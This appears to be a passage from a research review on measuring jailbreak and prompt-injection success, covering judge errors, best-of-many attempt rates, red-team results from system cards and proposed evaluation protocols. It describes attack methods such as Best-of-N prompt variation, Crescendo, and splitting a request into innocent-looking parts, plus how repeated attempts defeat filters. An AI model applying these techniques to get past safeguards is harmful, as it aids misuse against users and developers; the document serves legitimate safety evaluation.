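Three of the same researchers took part in a much larger check, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), which collected human ratings of 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. The answers came from four open models under five attacks. Raters used a scale from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful.

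The paper reports 1,437 of these answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but reverses the percentages, giving 78% harmful and 22% harmless. It also reports that the number of answers falls steadily from rating 1 to rating 5, which supports the counts. If the counts are right, people confirmed only about 22% of the flagged answers, a far smaller share than in the earlier check. Different attacks and many answers per request may explain part of the difference.

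The errors also changed the ranking of attacks. Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered prompts per request, had the highest success rate in one comparison. It fell to last place when Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people confirmed.

That correction may understate Best-of-N's success rate. Multiplying by the share of flagged answers that are genuine is right when a broken request has one flagged answer, but a request may have many. If 20% of flagged answers are genuine and a request has ten flagged answers, the chance that at least one is genuine is between 20%, if the errors all occur together, and 89%, if they are independent. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

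They also tested four other judges on a balanced subset and found accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's judge, for example, scored 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% on those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The same judge had 93% agreement with human labels in HarmBench, but the new test included only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so it contained few clear refusals, which are easy to judge. The low accuracy therefore applies to doubtful answers, but a single doubtful answer can decide the result for a request in a best-of-many test.

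### Adding more judges

One remedy is to require several judges to agree. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 &amp; Opus 4.8 Models* sent 6,840 attempts to five judges from different developers and counted a jailbreak only if at least four called the answer harmful. The share that each judge called harmful varied widely:

| Judge | Attempts called harmful |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 66.5% |
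| Qwen3.8 Max | 66.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.0% |

Gemini calls an answer harmless 80% of the time, and the rule then requires the other four judges to be unanimous. Those four agree with one another on 81% to 89% of attempts, but Gemini agrees with them on 53% to 59%. Gemini could be missing harmful answers, or the other four could be flagging harmless ones. Human labels would be needed to tell which.

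The rule works best when the judges make different mistakes. If each of five judges wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers independently, four would almost never flag the same harmless answer, but if all five flagged the same 1%, the panel would be no better than a single judge.

Schwinn and colleagues found that their judges made many of the same mistakes. On some requests, the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with the human raters. One judge was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% of the time on answers that all the others had misjudged. These judges were specialised safety models, mostly older and smaller than the five in the Fable study, so those five may share fewer errors.

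### Requiring every verdict to agree

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tried a different remedy, which repeats the verdict of a single judge. They count a prompt as successful only if all k verdicts are harmful:

$$\mathrm{CAS}(k)=\prod_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

CAS stands for "consistency for attack success", and each r is 1 for a harmful verdict and 0 otherwise. The researchers conclude that single verdicts overstate success by 12 to 24 points, the drop described earlier between one verdict and ten.

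The judge's temperature had the largest effect. The paper's introduction says raising it from 0 to 1 "inflates" the single-verdict rate by up to 54 points, but the results section says it "collapses" the rate by up to 54 points. The detailed example supports the results section. With ten verdicts required, the success rate of Crescendo, an attack that works over several conversation turns, fell from 86% to 32%.

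Fairly little noise could cause such a fall. If each verdict on a harmful answer is correct 91% of the time, ten in a row are all correct only about 39% of the time, which would lower 86% to roughly 33%. A single verdict would lower it only to 78%.

The rule of ten therefore also rejects answers judged harmful in nine of ten verdicts. The drop of 12 to 24 points is the difference between a lenient rule and a very strict one, and without human labels it can't show how far single verdicts overstate success. A majority of ten verdicts would remove most of the judge's random noise without rejecting an answer over one dissenting verdict. Running the judge at temperature 0 makes its verdicts repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

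The attacks kept their order when the target model's temperature changed, but this is weak evidence that rankings are stable. The results section describes a set of only ten requests. An appendix instead calculates confidence intervals for 1,000 requests with five seeds each, although JailbreakBench, the source of the requests, has only 100 harmful ones. Reported rates such as 96%, 86%, 80% and 32% are consistent with 50 runs, or ten requests with five seeds each. With 50 runs, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and more if runs of the same request tend to give the same result. A change in order between two attacks with similar success rates could easily go undetected in an experiment of that size.

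Monteuuis and colleagues also applied the strict rule while the attack was still searching for prompts. Accepting a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts, instead of one, raised the final ten-verdict rate by 12 to 30 points. An attack with a large budget can therefore find prompts that pass the strict test. Some of these will produce answers that are actually harmful, but the search will also keep any answer that the judge wrongly labels harmful every time.

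### Reliability is a different quantity from risk

An all-must-succeed rule can also apply to attempts instead of verdicts. If attempts at a request are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ succeed is $p^k$. The average of $p^k$ over a test set measures how dependable the attack is.

This measure is a poor guide to the risk that an attacker succeeds at least once. A request with p = 10% has a 65% chance of yielding a harmful answer within ten attempts, but only a one in ten billion chance of yielding one all ten times. One success is enough for someone who wants a single piece of dangerous information, while someone who builds an automated service on a jailbreak needs it to work nearly every time.

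The two measures can even rank attacks in opposite orders. The Beta distributions that Feng and colleagues fitted to three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini allow a rough calculation of how often ten attempts would all succeed:

| Attack | All of 10 attempts succeed (from the fit) | At least one of 1,000 succeeds (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Appended text (ADV-LLM) | 9% | 75.2% |
| Random text changes | 0.3% | 92.6% |
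| Rewritten requests (Jailbreak-R1) | 0.1% | 99.97% |

ADV-LLM is the most dependable of the three because it succeeds on some requests almost every time, though it rarely succeeds on many others. The first column is approximate because Feng and colleagues tested their fits on the chance of at least one success.

A tester can reduce judging errors by repeating or checking the verdict on each answer. This doesn't change what the test measures, as long as a request still counts as broken if any one answer is confirmed as harmful.

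### Does success keep rising above temperature 1?

Two studies got different results from repeated attempts at high temperatures. Beyer and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 times. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer peaked near temperature 1 and dropped sharply above it, as the answers became incoherent. Chouldechova and colleagues took 49 answers per request from Llama 2 13B, and their success rate was still rising at temperature 2.

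The judges could explain the disagreement. Beyer and colleagues used the StrongREJECT judge, which is designed to give low scores to useless answers. Chouldechova and colleagues used a small classifier from Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. The same classifier gave 80% in the experiment with 100 answers per request, where the strict judge gave 50%, and it scored the translation attack at 62.7%. Its developers had to filter out answers consisting only of special tokens because it flagged them as harmful. If it also flags some of the gibberish that appears at temperature 2, the best-of-49 rate would keep rising even as useful answers became rarer.

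More false alarms could also explain why the single-attempt rate on Llama 2 7B rose with temperature under this classifier, but so could a real weakening of refusals.

The target models may also matter. Llama 3.1 chooses each token from a vocabulary about four times as large as Llama 2's, so a high temperature may give more total probability to unsuitable tokens and make its answers incoherent sooner. The experiments also used different requests and different numbers of answers per request. Researchers could measure how much of the conflict comes from judging by scoring the saved answers from both experiments with both judges and having people read a sample of the answers generated at temperature 2.

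Up to temperature 1, the studies broadly agree that more randomness helps an attacker who makes many attempts. The most doubtful result is the 83% success rate that Chouldechova and colleagues got by repeating plain requests to Llama 2 7B, because they used temperature 2 and the more lenient judge. Repetition still reached 72% under the judge that Chu and colleagues used, so it remains a strong baseline for more elaborate attacks, though perhaps not as strong as 83% suggests.

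## What developers and evaluators report, and the protocols proposed

Some published safety reports already include tests with many attempts per scenario. Anthropic gives detailed figures of this kind in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.)

Those figures mostly concern prompt injection, in which someone other than the user hides an instruction in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. The chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds is calculated the same way for both, but a model that resists one kind of attack may still be weak against the other.

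### One attempt and two hundred

The security firm Gray Swan ran 1,804 prompt injections against Anthropic's models in 37 scenarios. The table shows an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once.

| Attempts | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| 15 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 6.5% |

The order is the same at every budget. We would expect this with rates so low and only 15 attempts, because each rate is still growing almost in proportion to the number of attempts. Fable 5.1's first figure is imprecise because it comes from five successes in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.16%.

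A harder test gave an automated attacker, Shade, 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan has two versions of Shade and trained both on the scenarios used in the test. The newer version had longer training on more varied attacks. These are the results with extended thinking (reasoning before the answer) and without the extra filters that look for injected instructions:

| Target | Older attacker: attempts that succeed | Older attacker: scenarios broken | Newer attacker: attempts that succeed | Newer attacker: scenarios broken |
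|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |

A very large attempt budget can hide differences between models, as can a single attempt. The older attacker's single-attempt success rate against Opus 5 is less than a third of its rate against Fable 5.1, but over 200 attempts it breaks almost as many scenarios on Opus 5. The newer attacker breaks nearly every scenario, so the number of broken scenarios doesn't distinguish models whose single-attempt rates range from 19% to 91%.

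The order changes in a few places between counting successful attempts and counting affected scenarios, but only by one or two scenarios. In a similar test of agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, two of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, in two of 14 scenarios. Five succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore looks better by attempts and worse by scenarios, but the counts are far too small to rank the two models.

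Changing the attacker had a larger effect. Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the older Shade attacker but much less safe against the newer one. The gap with the newer attacker is 34 percentage points, nearly four standard errors even if we assume that every attempt at a given scenario has the same outcome. On the same assumption, the gap with the older attacker is about 1.3 standard errors, so the evidence for a full reversal is incomplete.

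It is also unclear which model those figures describe. Anthropic's safety classifiers can pass a suspicious request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 in the test with the older attacker. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The row labelled "Fable 5.1" is a fair measure of the product a customer would use, but it provides little information about Fable 5.1 itself.

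The tables record whether thinking was on, but none gives a temperature. Gray Swan found that runs marked "without thinking" in earlier cards had used thinking, because a default setting in Anthropic's API had changed.

Percentages from small sets of scenarios can look more precise than they are. VentureBeat reported that attacks on the graphical interface broke Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, and in 57.1% with safeguards. These figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number used in the later card. If the earlier test also used 14, one more broken scenario would have raised either figure by about seven points.

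An older result shows how much p, the chance of success per attempt, can differ between scenarios. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. If every scenario had the same p, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%, the highest possible with an average p of 4.7%. The reported rate is close to that maximum after ten attempts, but after a hundred, more than a third of the scenarios still had no successful attack.

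### A system prompt that reorders current models

The Fable 5.1 card also compares models with and without a system prompt. Anthropic sent them plain harmful requests in seven languages, first through its API with no system prompt and then with the prompt used on its consumer site, claude.ai. The table gives rates of harmful answers, calculated from the published rates of harmless ones.

| Target | No system prompt | claude.ai prompt |
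|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.06% ± 0.21 | 0.46% ± 0.07 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% ± 0.15 | 0.80% ± 0.07 |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% ± 0.16 | 1.46% ± 0.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% ± 0.73 | 0.47% ± 0.08 |

Fable 5.1 moves from last place without the claude.ai prompt to a tie for first with it, and its gaps with Opus 5 are well outside the margins in both columns. Without the prompt, most of its deficit to Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request and then add practical detail meant to reduce harm, which Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted against it. The prompt removed much of this behavior.

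This is a clearer reversal than the ones between older open models, but the requests included no jailbreak attack, so it may not hold when models are attacked. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Anthropic averages results with and without thinking for models that offer both, while Fable 5.1 always thinks. The prompt also made all four models refuse more harmless requests, with Sonnet 5's rate rising from 0.59% to 1.54%.

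In another test, Anthropic gave the models 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, with the system prompt of its coding product. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. These averages don't determine which model had more requests that it failed to refuse at least once in ten attempts. The share of such requests could be anywhere from 10% to 97% for Mythos 5.1 and from 16% to 100% for Opus 5. Anthropic already has the ten verdicts for each request, so it could publish the exact figures without running new tests.

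### OpenAI's worst tenth

OpenAI's main published measure varies the attack instead of repeating it. On its evaluations hub, OpenAI reports "goodness@0.1" for StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests and known jailbreak techniques. This score is the share of safe answers against the 10% of techniques that work best for each request.

Suppose a test has 20 jailbreak techniques, so goodness@0.1 counts only the two most effective ones for each request. If one technique breaks every request and the other 19 never work, 95% of answers are safe, but goodness@0.1 is 50%. Under a best-of-20 count, every request would be broken. Goodness@0.1 therefore falls between an average and a best-of-many rate.

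Goodness@0.1 also depends on how many techniques are tested and how many answers each one gets. Suppose 20 techniques each have a 5% chance of success on any request, and each gets one answer. The score counts only the two worst results, chosen after the fact, so it picks out lucky successes and comes to about 55%. With 100 such techniques, the worst ten results would count, and the expected score would be much closer to 50%. Two scores are comparable only if the tests used the same techniques and the same number of answers for each.

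OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, from May 2026, has separate sections for jailbreaks and prompt injection. OpenAI states that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer sessions. A claim like this could be true for one attempt and false for a hundred, so its meaning depends on how many attempts the evaluation allowed.

### Government tests and public leaderboards

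In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) published work on agent hijacking. It repeated each attack because an agent that ignores an injected instruction once may follow it the next time. The institute found that repetition raised the success rate and advised evaluators to test over several attempts.

The same center and the UK AI Security Institute later worked with Gray Swan and several developers on the benchmark of 37 scenarios described above, which reports results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Its attacks come from public competitions in which people targeted particular models. Those models tend to do worse on the benchmark because competitors tailored the attacks to them, so Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targeted. A ranking that included both groups would partly reflect which models had been targeted.

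Test conditions still differ between companies. Gray Swan ran the Claude models with Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers but without its special defenses against prompt injection. Anthropic understands that the other companies' models ran on their public services, with whatever safeguards those include. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust of the other companies' models, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, compared with 6.5% for Fable 5, the least robust of the three Claude models. Differences in safeguards could explain a gap of that size.

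FAR.AI's public leaderboard ranks models by what a reliable jailbreak would cost the attacker, so the score accounts for the attacker's budget. Fang and colleagues run a public leaderboard based on attack success rate, with the same dataset and judge for all models. Anyone can submit a new attack, which keeps the test current but also changes the scores of old models. For example, attacks that present the request as code or a formal query averaged a 65.2% success rate on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Three more attacks of this kind, with the same average on GPT-5.1, would raise its mean over all attacks from 29.5% to 32.7% and would probably lower gpt-oss-120B's.

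The attacks run with their published settings, so a rank on this leaderboard does not correspond to any particular number of attempts. Fang and colleagues leave choosing attacks under a fixed budget to future work.

### What limits a real attacker

Anthropic calls its 200-attempt tests deliberately permissive. The attacker trains on the exact scenarios in the test, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and is more likely to be detected with each further attempt.

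A ban can be added to the arithmetic. Suppose each failed attempt carries a probability b of ending the attack. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,b}$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1% and each failure carries a ban risk of b = 2%, an attacker has a 34% chance of succeeding before being banned. With p = 10%, the chance is 85%. Without bans, an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed in either case. A 2% ban risk per failure allows about 50 attempts on average, so ASR@50 is a more realistic basis for ranking models than ASR@10,000. An attacker with many accounts would get more attempts, and one who runs an open model on their own computer faces no bans.

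Cost does little to limit repeated attempts when requests are short. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt with 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens costs about five cents, and 200 attempts cost under $10. Agent tasks and long reasoning cost far more.

Filters on inputs and outputs help most when they block the same request every time. In Anthropic's coding test with the newer Shade, the filters for injected instructions cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. Judging the filters by the per-attempt rate alone would therefore overrate their protection against a persistent attacker.

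Developers also look for misuse after it happens. OpenAI lists offline detection and threat disruption among its safeguards, along with trained refusals and classifiers. This detection may come too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but it can stop an attacker from using the account again.

The attacker also has to recognize a success. Anthropic's coding attacks have an automatic check, such as whether a program encrypted a set of files, and an attacker could test code the same way. Other kinds of advice are harder to check. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest held only general public information. If 1% of answers are harmful and an attacker mistakes 5% of the rest for harmful ones, only 17% of the answers the attacker accepts are actually harmful.

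Skilled people also find attacks that a sampling test, which repeats one request, would miss. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it about 6,500 requests. In their most productive sessions, they split a task into parts that each looked innocent, then used a second, weaker model to help put the parts together.

### Many users who each ask once

Bans and rate limits apply to single accounts, but a popular model has many users. If a million people each make one attempt and the average p is 0.01%, about 100 will get a harmful answer. That total depends only on the average, so ranking by ASR@1 is appropriate for this kind of risk, provided the test requests resemble what people ask. Estimates of the average made with greedy decoding can still be wrong.

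The average is hard to measure when almost all of it comes from a few unusual requests that a small test is likely to miss. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this problem. They estimate p for each request in a modest sample and look at how the largest values grow as the sample grows. Let Q(n) be the value of p that about one request in n exceeds. They find that it follows

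$$-\log Q(n)\approx a\,n^{-b}$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the sample. In an invented example, suppose the riskiest request in a thousand has a p of one in a million, and the riskiest in ten thousand has a p of one in ten thousand. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the riskiest request in a hundred thousand will have a p of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in a million about 1.7%. A behavior that testers never saw would then occur in normal use.

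This forecast extrapolates to a larger number of different requests, while those in the section on repeated attempts extrapolate to more tries at the same requests. It fails if deployment brings kinds of requests that were not in the sample, which is likely when attackers adapt or share prompts that work. It also requires the value of p, which a greedy test can't measure.

### The proposed protocols

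In their 2025 position paper, Beyer and colleagues ask researchers to fix either the budget or the success rate when they compare attacks. If neither matches, the comparison is sound only when one attack is better in every respect. Most papers report a single budget, usually the one with the highest success rate. GCG, for instance, looks wasteful at its default 500 steps, but it succeeds on many requests after far fewer. A curve of success against budget would show this and let readers pick the budget that fits their concern.

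They also want separate labels for attacks scored on one final prompt and attacks scored as successful if any of many attempts works. They recommend sampling several answers from the target model under realistic settings, instead of one greedy answer, and judging each independently.

Another proposal is to report error bars. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 58%. Many papers use fewer requests, sometimes only 40 or 50 chosen from a larger set. When each group picks its own subset, the next group has to rerun every earlier method, so the field as a whole saves no computing.

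They compared two judges, the HarmBench and StrongREJECT classifiers, on about 5.3 million answers. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 points for some attacks and 24 points for some models. They recommend reporting results from more than one judge and having people check around 100 answers for every new attack or defense.

Checking a judge on a hundred answers is enough to show that it is very unreliable, but not enough to validate it for a test with many attempts. If people check its verdicts on 100 harmless answers and find no mistakes, its error rate on such answers could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, if errors are independent, the judge would mark 78% of requests that never drew a harmful answer as broken within 50 attempts. In tests with many attempts, people need to read the flagged answers themselves.

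Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own proposals. Small test sets let university groups try ideas quickly, and 50 requests are enough to detect a large effect. Other areas of machine learning made rapid progress with flawed measures, and new jailbreak attacks and defenses keep appearing. These are good reasons to use rough tests to find out whether a new method works at all, but not to rank methods or models, because a ranking has to separate ones that may perform similarly.

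Other researchers have proposed ways to fill some of the gaps. Chouldechova et al. and Nguyen et al. both repeat the plain request as many times as the attack, to show what the attack adds. Publishing the verdict for each request allows the paired comparisons that Miller and Wang recommend, and recording seeds lets others rerun a sampled test.

### Dividing ten thousand answers

Suppose a tester can collect 10,000 answers per model and wants to know the success rates at 1, 10 and 50 attempts. Testing more requests makes every estimate more precise, but measuring ASR@50 directly takes at least 50 attempts per request.

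The table is based on an assumed Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution for p, which gives true rates of 10%, 45% and 72%. Each cell shows the standard error in percentage points, and a dash means the design can't measure the rate without extrapolating.

| Design | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 requests, 1 attempt each | 0.3 | – | – |
| 1,000 requests, 10 attempts each | 0.5 | 1.6 | – |
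| 200 requests, 50 attempts each | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 requests, 100 attempts each | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The best design makes exactly as many attempts per request as the largest budget of interest and uses the remaining attempts to test more requests. Here that means 200 requests with 50 attempts each. Increasing to 100 attempts per request makes all three estimates worse because it halves the number of requests.

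With that design, two models tested on separate sets of requests would need to differ by about nine points at 50 attempts for the gap to be statistically significant. If both models are tested on the same requests and their results have a correlation of 0.5, a gap of about six points is enough.

The tester can estimate ASR@50 more precisely by stopping work on a request once someone has confirmed a harmful answer to it. Under the same assumptions, a request then takes 22 attempts on average instead of 50, so the same 10,000 answers cover about 450 requests, and the standard error of ASR@50 falls from 3.2 points to 2.1. ASR@1 becomes less precise, with a standard error of 1.4 points, because it now depends mainly on the first attempt at each request.

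Early stopping is safe only if a person confirms each success. If testing on a request stops at the first answer the judge flags, a false alarm is permanently counted as a success. With 450 requests and a success rate of 72%, people would read at least 324 answers per model, and perhaps twice as many if half of the judge's flags are wrong. In practice, the tester would send flagged answers to readers in batches, after every few attempts, and continue with the requests that have no confirmed success.

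A tester may run out of requests before running out of money. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviors, and with 100 requests, no number of attempts can bring the standard error of ASR@50 in this example below 3.5 points.
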